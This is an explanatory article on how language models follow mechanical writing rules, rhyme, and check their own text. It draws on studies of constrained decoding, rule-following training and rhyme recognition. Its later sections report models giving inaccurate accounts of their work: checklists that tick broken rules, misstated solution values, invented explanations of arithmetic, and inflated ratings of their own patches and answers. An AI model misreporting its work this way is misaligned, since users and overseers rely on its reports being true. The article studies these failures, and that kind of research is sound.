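Models follow a single rule 72% of the time, and each additional rule reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to results from prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

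At *k* = 8, the formula gives 41%, which matches the measured rate. Only 5.7% of texts with eight rules kept all eight, but that is still about seventy times the 0.08% (0.41⁸) expected if each rule had an independent 41% chance of being kept.

Most of the discrepancy comes from averaging over different cases. If one model keeps each rule 80% of the time and another keeps each rule 2% of the time, their average is 41%. The first model keeps all eight rules 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the time and the second almost never does, so together they succeed on about 8% of texts. That is about a hundred times 0.41⁸, the rate calculated from their average. The real models differ nearly as much, since at eight rules GPT-5.5 kept 80% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 12%.

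Prompts also differ in difficulty. A model is much more likely to follow every rule in an easy set, such as a banned word and a ban on digits, than in a hard set. This matters even within one model. When given six rules, GPT-5.5 followed 86% of them. If every rule had the same independent chance of being followed, 40% of its texts would follow all six, but at least half did.

When Vasileva compared texts from the same model with the same number of rules, failures on different rules within a prompt were close to independent. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences also fails a rule that the sentences' first letters spell a given word. She found almost no pairs in which one rule made the other easier to follow, so a user can't avoid the decline by choosing compatible rules.

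GPT-5.5 led by a wide margin. It kept 98% of single rules, and its success rate fell below half only at seven rules. Twelve of the fifteen models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Some of the spread reflects how much the models could write, because the output limit includes any reasoning before the answer. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five rules instead of three. GPT-5.5 came first with the smaller limit, so the limit doesn't explain its lead. Telling models to plan before writing made no consistent difference, and letting them retry or correct a text added only one or two rules to what they could manage.

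### Filtering tokens during writing

The most dependable way to keep a letter rule is to remove the choice. In constrained decoding, the software that picks each token first sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest:

P′(*x*) = P(*x*) / (total probability of the allowed tokens), for each allowed token *x*.

Wright tied down the e key on his typewriter while writing *Gadsby*, though a few e's still slipped in. A filter that blocks forbidden letters does something similar for a language model. When Roush and colleagues applied such a filter to GPT-2, forbidden choices fell from 28.2% to zero. A filtered lipogram follows the rule whether or not the model can check it. A filter against e also prevents the model from writing "I avoided the letter e" at the end, because that sentence contains the letter.

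A filter that blocks tokens containing a forbidden letter guarantees only that the letter won't appear. Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Gatsby without the 'E'*, used one to rewrite *The Great Gatsby*. When they had only told models to rewrite the text without the letter e, the models often deleted the e's and left broken words. The final method blocked every token with an e and used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained further on paraphrases. It generated ten candidates for each paragraph and kept the one closest in meaning to the original. The result contained no e, and a grammar checker found about as many mistakes in it as in Fitzgerald's prose. Without the extra training, in a test on the first 200 paragraphs, similarity to the original fell from 0.69 to 0.30 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

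Even the best version lost much of the sense. In the novel, the narrator's father gives him advice, introduced by "he told me". Both pronouns contain an e, so the rewritten version has "I told him", which reverses who spoke. The narrator's return "from the East" became a return "to India". The similarity score captures such losses only roughly. The full rewritten novel scored 0.71, while a barely readable version made by deleting every e scored 0.61. The researchers also banned each of the other letters in turn. Banning a letter no more common than u, which makes up about 3.6% of English text, lowered the similarity only slightly, and the similarity fell steadily as the banned letters became more common.

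Melcer and colleagues explain why a filter distorts text. If a model writes two tokens, each A or B with equal probability, then AA, AB, BA and BB each have a 25% chance. If a rule forbids AA, the other three should each have a one-in-three chance. But the filter acts only at the second token, when half of the texts have already started with A. Those texts must all continue with B, so AB comes up 50% of the time. In a real lipogram, the model may begin a word whose natural ending contains the forbidden letter, and the filter then forces it to finish the word some other way.

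They tested this with Mistral-7B, a small model, on 25 prompts that asked for a short text without one of the five vowels. One filtered text, on how to tie a tie without the letter i, measured the cloth in "unches". Others used Cyrillic letters that look like the banned Latin ones. The researchers compared the filter with two methods that go back when a forbidden letter appears. One restarts the whole text and rules out the failed attempt. The other, their own, usually goes back only a few tokens, to a place where the model had other good options. Four AI researchers rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them:

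| Method | Quality (1–5) | Keeps the intent of the rule (1–3) | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Token filter | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Restart from the beginning | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
| Step back a few tokens | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

Every uncontrolled text broke its rule. Restarting rarely produced a finished text within the limit of 2,000 runs and often left only a word or two. Stepping back nearly matched the quality of free writing at about four times the computation. With 25 texts per method and one rater for each, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between filtering and stepping back is close to a full point.

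Filters are less suited to rules about whole words. Roush and colleagues point out that most models don't indicate whether a token completes a word or only begins one. A filter that allows only five-letter words therefore can't determine whether to allow a three-letter token when it appears. A filter also can't easily enforce a word count, because the text doesn't break the rule until it ends too soon or runs too long.

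### Training on rules that a program can check

Developers can instead train the model to follow rules. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a verifier checks each one, and training makes passing answers more likely. It is difficult to teach the general skill of following rules rather than a particular list of them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which tests this skill with 58 types of rule that do not appear in IFEval. Many models that scored above 80% on IFEval did far worse on IFBench, where GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

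They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 on the IFEval rules and 29 new ones, none of them from IFBench, with one or several rules in each prompt. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. On the IFBench rules about words, which cover choices inside the text, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. The training therefore carried over to rules the model had not seen, though it still failed most of them. Training on good examples alone carried over less well to counts. When Weng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on texts that had passed, its pass rate rose by 19 percentage points on word-level rules but only 3 on whole-text rules.

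After training, the Tülu model followed the rules better, but its writing got worse. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, the prompt gave a problem about the price of flowers and added rules on length, keywords and highlighted sections. The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, without addressing the problem.

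Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a second reward from a model trained to score general quality. A text that passed the verifier earned an extra point if its quality score was above 7 and otherwise lost half a point, while a text that failed kept its original reward. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30.0 and IFEval 86.1. Training with both rewards ended after 1,100 steps instead of the typical 2,000, which may explain part of the shortfall.

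## Rhyme: writing it and recognising it

A filter can enforce a ban on a letter because each token's letters are fixed. Rhyme, however, depends on sound, which spelling doesn't reliably indicate. Two words rhyme perfectly if they share the stressed vowel and every sound after it, so "night" rhymes with "kite" but "cough" doesn't rhyme with "tough".

A model trained only on text has to learn how words sound indirectly. Spelling helps, since words that end in the same letters often rhyme. Verse also helps, because poets have often put "praise" and "days" at the ends of nearby lines, and a model gets better at predicting poems by learning that the two go together. But if spelling hides a rhyme and few poets have used it, the training text holds little evidence of it.

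### One quatrain, two tasks

Here is another made-up stanza:

> They carved his name upon a stone  
> And gave the captain praise,  
> But all who sailed with him were gone  
> Within a dozen days.

Only "praise" and "days" rhyme, because "stone" and "gone" have different vowels in most accents. The scheme is ABCB, also written xaxa, where x marks an unrhymed line. Many ballads use this scheme.

When a model has to finish the fourth line of a verse, it may need a word that rhymes with "praise" and suits the story. It can choose the most familiar rhyme from words such as "days", "ways" and "blaze", without having to decide whether a pair like "stone" and "gone" rhymes.

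Naming the scheme is harder because the answer depends on all six pairs of lines. Spelling is misleading here, since "stone" and "gone" share their last three letters but don't rhyme, while "praise" and "days" rhyme but end in different letters. A model that judged by spelling would wrongly answer ABAC, and one that fell back on the most common patterns would wrongly answer ABAB or AABB.

A program can check whether two words rhyme by looking up their pronunciations. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a machine-readable list of English pronunciations, gives "praise" as P R EY Z and "days" as D EY Z, which match from the vowel onwards. "Stone" ends in OW N and "gone" in AO N, which don't match. This method fails on words that the dictionary lacks, and it also finds accidental rhymes between distant lines of unrhymed poems. To reduce these accidental matches, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026),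 a study of model-written verse, also made a separate count of rhymes within a short distance. Even with a limit of two lines, each model had used at least 3,794 different words in rhyming pairs. This figure doesn't measure how often the models rhymed successfully, but it shows that they don't depend on a handful of stock rhymes.

### Finding the rhymes in a finished poem

Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, tested rhyme recognition in seven languages. Two experts marked the rhymes in 100 poems per language. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 received the same poems one at a time, with a limerick as a worked example, and had to group the line-end words that rhymed.

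The researchers treated each rhyming pair of lines as a link and compared two sets of links with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (links in both sets) / (links in the first set + links in the second set).

The captain's stanza has one correct link. An answer of ABAB contains two links, one of them correct, and scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. An answer of AABB has two wrong links and scores 0.

The experts didn't agree perfectly with each other. They differed over near-rhymes such as "memory" and "amity", and over how far apart two lines can be and still rhyme. Their agreement is therefore a fairer standard than a perfect score. The researchers also ran rhymeTagger, a much simpler program. It searches a collection of verse for pairs of line-end words that occur together more often than chance would produce, and learns from them which combinations of sounds rhyme. Nobody has to label any rhymes for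 it. The table gives each system's score against whichever expert it matched better:

| Language | The two experts | rhymeTagger | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| German | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| English | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| French | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
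| Russian | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Slovene | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

The simple program beat every language model in every language. Its results were weak in Russian because the phonetic transcription it relied on put some stresses in the wrong place, and in Slovene because the experts marked rhymes between lines too far apart for its settings. Among the language models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet in French agreed with an expert as closely as the two experts agreed with each other, and with only one of them.

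The language models often missed rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days" or "drawn" and "on". They also grouped words whose endings look alike but sound different. One group contained "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which all end in e but don't rhyme.

More rarely, a model got the rhyme scheme wrong. Given a ballad in xaxa, where only the second and fourth lines of each stanza rhyme, it listed the lines as couplets (aabb), pairing "head" with "stallion" and "bass" with "rapscallion". The actual rhyme was "stallion" with "rapscallion". The published list has twelve such pairs, and none of them rhymes. "Head" and "stallion" don't look alike either, so spelling doesn't explain the error. The model seems to have imposed a common scheme on the poem without comparing the words.

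Plecháč and colleagues point out the irony that the same models write rhymed verse perfectly well. A model can choose rhymes it is sure of when it writes, but when it reads it has to judge whatever the poet chose. It can therefore finish the captain's stanza correctly and then mislabel it as ABAB, the kind of mistake the haircut commenter reported in ChatGPT. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because humans wrote its poems. A model's own rhymes are probably easier for it to recognise, since it tends to pick familiar ones. The three models are also old by late 2026, and the researchers asked them for a list of rhymes without any reasoning first.

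### What models store about sound

Plecháč and colleagues call it "likely" that the language models did badly because they lack any phonetic representation. The errors fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. Experiments on the internals of other models contradict its strongest form, that language models have no phonetic representation at all.

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a probe to identify the speech sounds in words from the internal numbers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model trained on text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the numbers inside a model. It succeeded for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they gave it random numbers instead. They then altered the model's internal numbers for the word "leet", subtracting the direction for its "ee" vowel and adding the one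 for the vowel in "let". As they strengthened the change, the model's suggested rhymes switched to the new vowel. The model evidently contains information about sound and uses it to produce rhymes.

The closest test of recognition is in Liao and Shi (2026), *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*. They collected 200 rhyming word pairs whose last three letters differ, so that spelling could not reveal the rhyme, and 200 pairs that don't rhyme. Probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters distinguished the two groups with about 80% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The information was usually clearest in the middle layers, so a model may store more about rhyme than its answers show.

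They also put a slash between the letters of each word, which makes the tokenizer process each letter separately. In the best layer, accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 66% to 79% for the much older GPT-2. This is direct evidence that tokenization hides some information about how words sound. Extra training on text that included phonetic spellings improved results on three sound-related tasks but lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by about 1%.

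A model may store a word's sound and still fail to use it. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) studied this in Chinese, where the written form of a word gives less help with its sound than an alphabet does. Models were generally better than people at writing single characters in pinyin, the standard romanization. The researchers then replaced characters in well-known four-character idioms with others of the same sound and asked for the original. Native speakers recovered nearly all of them, but GPT-4o recovered only 62%.

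When the researchers split this task in two, GPT-4o turned the disguised idioms into pinyin with 99.6% accuracy and recovered idioms from pinyin with 94.6% accuracy. Doing the steps in sequence should succeed about 94% of the time. The model could do each step, but it often failed to combine them when it had to answer immediately.

Rhyme showed a similar gap. The models had to write a sentence that rhymed with a line from a song, either on the last syllable or on the last two. A program converted each sentence to pinyin to check the rhyme, and the researchers disqualified sentences that copied the song's final characters.

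| Model | Last syllable rhymes | Last two syllables rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B (reasons first) | 83% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons first) | 97% | 85% |

A model can use familiar word pairs to produce single rhymes, but these help much less with double rhymes. The two models in the table that reasoned before answering did far better on double rhymes, and records of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a related task show it converting words to pinyin and comparing the parts. But Qwen3-8B fell from 40% to 13% on single rhymes when it reasoned first, because it tended to get stuck repeating itself. Even DeepSeek-R1 sometimes matched *qù* with *gǔ*, because pinyin writes their different vowels with the same letter, as English spelling can.

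These results favour a milder version of Plecháč and colleagues' explanation, in which models have partial information about sound, tokens obscure some of it, and models use it unreliably unless they write it out. Nobody has yet shown that this accounts for the errors on European poems, because the tests of models' internals used small open models and isolated words. A direct test would be to give GPT-4o the same poems with a phonetic transcription beside each line and see whether its score rises.

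### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The best-known result on how models write rhyme comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had expected the model to write word by word and pick a rhyme only at the end.

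To find out, they built a more readable substitute for the model out of "features", internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to each word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They inserted "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

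The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features raised the probability of "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. So a model that writes one token at a time can plan a word several tokens ahead, at least for rhyme. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some planned words or the model doesn't always plan.

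Three later studies looked for the same behaviour in open models, where other researchers can repeat the work. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's internal state after lines ending in one rhyme sound and after lines ending in another, then added that difference to the model's internal state at the end of a new line. In most models, the next line then ended in the substituted rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme changed too. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

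Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in the Qwen-3 family. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed its couplets about 60% of the time, and changing its rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme. But the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines. These models seem to settle on a sound early and choose a word to fit it near the end of the line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest models of three families. When they replaced the information there, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, while the others kept drawing on the last word of the first line.

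The studies therefore agree that models carry a rhyme sound forward, but disagree about how much they shape a line around it. All of them measured what a model wrote next. To write the second line of a couplet, the model needs the sound of one earlier word. To name a scheme, it has to compare the ends of all the lines and turn the result into letters. Planning a rhyme uses neither skill. We also can't assume that a closing note draws on the plan, since Ma and Rui found rhyme information at places where most models didn't use it. An experimenter could test recognition by inserting "green" into the carrot couplet, so that the rhyme certainly fails, and then asking the model whether the couplet rhymes.

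### Programs that work out the sounds

If a model can't judge its rhymes reliably, a program can judge them instead. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) built such a program for Modern Greek. It divides words into syllables, finds the stress from the written accents, converts the spelling to sounds and compares the sounds from the stressed vowel onwards. It then labels the type of rhyme, including where the stress falls and whether the consonants before the stressed vowel match.

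They first asked language models to produce the same labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right about 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 54% at best. Naming the exact type of rhyme is harder than recognising that two lines rhyme, so these figures can't be compared with the F1 scores above. According to the abstract, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 54% only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the results show the same score with a plain prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did raise GPT-4o's score, from 8% to 50%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests 26 scored items per setting, although the paper describes 40 poems. One item would then move a score by almost four points. The program's 100% accuracy isn't independent evidence that it works, because its own labels counted as the correct answers.

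Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina blame tokens that cut across syllables, and Greek spelling, which has at least six ways to write the sound "ee". They give examples but didn't vary the tokens or the spelling to test this. But one of the examples is *krínoi* ("lilies") and *krínei* ("judges"), which sound identical. In one setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled them as the same word repeated, so the different spellings evidently didn't stop it from matching the sounds.

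For writing, the model drafts a poem, the program checks each rhyme, and any errors go back to the model as feedback, for up to 15 attempts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rhymed *agapó* ("I love") with *kséro* ("I know"). The program flagged this as an error, and a later draft paired *agapó* with *krató* ("I hold"), which does rhyme.

Without the loop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one valid poem out of 26, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote none. With it, 73%, 42% and 35% of their poems were valid, respectively. The low rates without the loop reflect strict rules as well as bad rhymes. For example, the program rejected *skliró* ("hard") and *thisavró* ("treasure"), which rhyme well, because the prompt had asked for a type in which the consonant before the stressed vowel must differ. Even with the loop, no model managed the most complicated combination of types. The models also had up to 15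 tries with the loop and only one without it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from the extra tries.

If the last draft still fails, the loop returns the poem with a warning, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's closing note to learn about the failure.

*Refining Metrical Constraints in LLM-Generated Poetry with Feedback*, by Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira, compares feedback from a program with feedback from language models. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, wrote poems to set line and syllable counts. They received feedback either from one of the two models in a separate session or from Erato, a rule-based tool for analysing verse. In a pilot test on six poems, Erato counted syllables correctly 76% of the time, Gemma 62% and Llama 25%. Feedback from any source helped, and Erato's helped most.

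Erato's feedback covered only lines and syllables, and the models sometimes met the syllable count by adding words to the ends of lines. In a poem about a briefcase, "Leather-bound and sturdy frame" became "Leather-bound and sturdy frame structure strongly". In other poems, the added words broke rhymes that had been correct in an earlier draft.

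## Why a model's check of its own text misses errors

Most users have no rhyme checker and must rely on the model's closing note about what its text achieved. The model may have written that note without examining the text, since such notes commonly follow finished work. Or it may have examined the text and missed the error. Asking for a check should help in the first case, but in the second, asking again may only produce the same wrong answer.

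The wording of the note can't show which of these happened, but experiments can. Suppose a model has written a stanza in which every word begins with s and is about to add its note. An experimenter changes "silent" to "quiet" in the transcript and measures how probable the model now finds the words "Every word begins with s". If the probability doesn't change, the note doesn't depend on the letters in the poem, and the model wrote it without checking them. If the probability drops slightly, the model has detected the error, but too weakly to change the note.

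Written reasoning is also useful evidence of whether a model checked its text. A model that lists its words one by one, marks "each" as correct and declares success has checked its text but missed the error. If a model claims success unprompted but finds the error as soon as a user asks it to go word by word, it could have checked and didn't.

### Claims with no sign of a check

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave models research briefs with five to eight firm rules each, such as limits on resources. Over several turns, the user asked for a more novel or stronger proposal, and the prompts told the model to end with a checklist of the rules. A model judge found 282 places where proposals from five commercial models broke or stretched a rule. The models' own checklists covered 229 of these, marking 223 as met and flagging none.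 The checklists also flagged none of the 4,052 rules that the proposals kept.

A tick on such a checklist doesn't show whether a rule was kept, because the models ticked kept and broken rules alike. They may have copied the rules from the prompt and ticked each one without checking, or they may have checked extremely leniently. The figures would look the same either way. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the models were about 97% accurate when Kruthof asked them to restate the rules in a separate copy of the conversation.

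A model can also misreport work that it did correctly. *ConstraintBench* (2026) had six models solve optimisation problems and state the value each solution achieved, then used a program to recalculate that value. Each model misreported it on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro found a correct assignment but stated 2.3 times its true value, so the number evidently didn't come from that assignment.

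A model's account of its work can differ from how it did the work, and the clearest evidence comes from arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add by predicting correct sums, and to explain addition by imitating people's explanations.

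A model may write "I checked each line" because people write such notes after checking their work. If so, the note reflects how people describe careful work and is weak evidence of what the model did.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tests whether a model can report a rule it learned in training. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from corrected recipes and the other from a reward for leaving the ingredients out, and neither version's training stated the rule in words. On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90% with both methods.

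The models' reports got worse with training. When asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the untrained model named 0.48 of the five on average, presumably by guessing, since it had no such rule. The version trained on recipes named 0.16, and the one trained by reward named 0.07. The trained models seem to have learned not to write words like "garlic" anywhere, including in a report about avoiding garlic. The reward penalised the ingredients' names whether the model was describing its own cooking or someone else's, and the trained models also became much less likely to mention these ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use (93% before training, 36% and 14% after).

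Agarwal's trained model couldn't list its prohibited ingredients on request, but its answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 88% accuracy, compared with 77% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. This was one small model that learned its rule in training, whereas a user's rule is in the prompt. The result is mainly a reason not to treat obeying a rule and reporting on it truthfully as one skill.

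### A checker with the writer's blind spots

If a model checks its own text, it uses the same network that made the mistake. Vasileva's benchmark, which combines up to twelve mechanical rules in one prompt, provides two tests of how much this matters.

In one test, Vasileva returned each text to the model that had written it and asked the model to check and revise it. The share of texts that met all their rules rose by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. She argues that a correcting pass helps most where the model is least reliable, because it fixes borderline texts. DeepSeek's result fits this explanation, but Claude gained less than GPT-5.5 despite starting from a lower score. The test also doesn't show whether a model overlooked an error or found it and couldn't fix it.

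In the other test, models wrote five texts for each prompt, and the prompt counted as a success if the verifier passed any of them. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

A model that succeeds on a third of its tries would then succeed on 87% of prompts, a gain of about 53 points. The measured gains were far smaller:

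| Model | Largest gain from five tries | Gain if the tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 points | 53 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 points | 54 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 points | 51 points |

A model that succeeds a third of the time may have a one-in-three chance on every prompt, in which case retrying helps a great deal. Or it may always succeed on a third of the prompts and never on the rest, which makes retrying useless. These models fall in between, since retrying gave about two-fifths of the gain predicted by an equal chance on every prompt. Nearly all the texts were different, so the models were writing new texts that failed on the same prompts.

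Errors that recur like this probably come from a lasting weakness in the model, such as a poor grasp of which words contain a letter, and that weakness is still there when the model checks its text. Agreement between a model's draft and its check is therefore weaker evidence that the draft is correct than agreement between two independent readers. The retries tested only writing, though, so they make it likely that writing and checking share a weakness but don't demonstrate it.

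*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested whether models agree with their own output. Across ten models and 491 concepts, the researchers asked a model to produce something that fits a concept and then asked the same model whether it did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models scored 0.89 when judging whether an example they had given was valid and 0.60 when judging lists of examples. Sometimes a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then failed to choose that option when it answered the question.

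Choosing the model that agrees with itself most doesn't reliably solve this. The researchers also had a collection of clinical mistakes by AI that physicians had confirmed, and the more self-consistent models reproduced more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for benchmark scores. This is a correlation across ten models in one field, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does show that consistent models can still make them. For example, a model that wrongly takes "stone" and "gone" for a rhyme can use the pair in a poem and then consistently confirm that the poem rhymes.

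A different model might miss different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted five errors in each of 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill at finding errors. Different models also found many of the same errors. Both reviews caught 37% to 46% of the errors that either caught when the models differed, compared with 52% when the same model did both.

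Larger studies agree that models share errors but disagree about whether models from the same developer share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when the analysis treated the judges' votes as independent, but the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for shared errors.

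### Text in the model's own turn

Markers in a chat transcript show whether the user or the model wrote each turn. When a model checks a poem it wrote earlier in the same conversation, the poem is in a turn marked as the model's, and this alone may change the verdict.

Researchers reported in 2024 that language models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse, according to the literature summary in Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026). Those experiments couldn't easily show whether the models lacked the knowledge to find the error or had it and didn't use it.

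Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer is in the model's turn, as though the model had just written it. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer, and defined the blind spot as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's turn).

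A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41%.

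Tsui traces this blind spot to training examples. In datasets commonly used to train chat models, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while answers written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, and further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76%. The models could evidently fix many of these errors but normally kept writing without doing so.

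But Tsui planted these errors, and the model might never make them itself. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The own-turn effect is therefore real but accounts for a small part of the natural errors in this test. Models may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them, which would be consistent with a shared blind spot.

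Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied newer models that rated their own work. The models wrote patches for software bugs, and test suites showed which patches worked. A model then rated the patch either in a fresh conversation, where it appeared in the user's message, or in the conversation where the model had written it. The AUROC again measured how well the ratings separated working from failing patches (0.5 means guessing). It was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. Compared with the fresh conversation, ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones.

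Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch barely changed the rating, so the effect doesn't depend on a claim of authorship. When the researchers placed another model's patch in the rater's own turn, the AUROC returned to 0.99, so the text's position alone doesn't cause the effect either. The effect was strongest when the text was in the model's turn and the model had actually written it. A developer who tests a model's checking on texts by other authors will therefore overestimate how well it checks its own.

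Khullar and colleagues studied code and ratings of quality, so the size of the effect may differ for a lipogram or a rhymed poem.

### Preference for their own writing

Models also tend to prefer their own answers when choosing among several. Khullar and colleagues distinguish this preference, which concerns the content of the text, from the effect of text being in the model's own turn. They summarise work from 2024 in which GPT-4 could often recognise its own writing, and models gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, as a model's own text usually is.

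*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that the early tests did not separate bias from quality. A strong model that always picks its own answer over a much weaker model's may be choosing the better answer.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every judge did this, including those whose answers ranked among the worst, and knowing which model had written which answer didn't explain it. A little of the gap comes from the method, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down. If all eight judges behaved alike, the real shift would be about 1.07 positions.

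A model that ranks its own poem the best of eight might still notice that the poem breaks a rule because "rest" doesn't begin with s. Self-preference therefore explains praise, or a model's choice among its drafts, more convincingly than it explains false claims about letters.

### Almost right taken for right

Many failed texts nearly meet their constraints, and a model checking its own text may pass them for that reason. In ordinary speech, 48 words can count as "fifty words". A model that judges the general fit between a text and a request may apply the same tolerance to a formal constraint, which must be met exactly.

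Kruthof's results fit this explanation. The judge scored each proposal from 0 to 4, and a score of 3 meant that the proposal had stretched a rule without clearly breaking it. Of the proposals that failed even though the model could restate the rules, 91% scored 3. Human raters were stricter than the judge on the same 486 rules. They marked 27 as broken, and the judge marked none. When stretched rules are included, the humans flagged 61 and the judge 26.

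The threshold also depends on the judge and its instructions. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Claude Opus 4.6, and telling the judge to be sceptical lowered most of the failing proposals' scores to below 3. The models may therefore have ticked some items on their checklists because they read "met" loosely.

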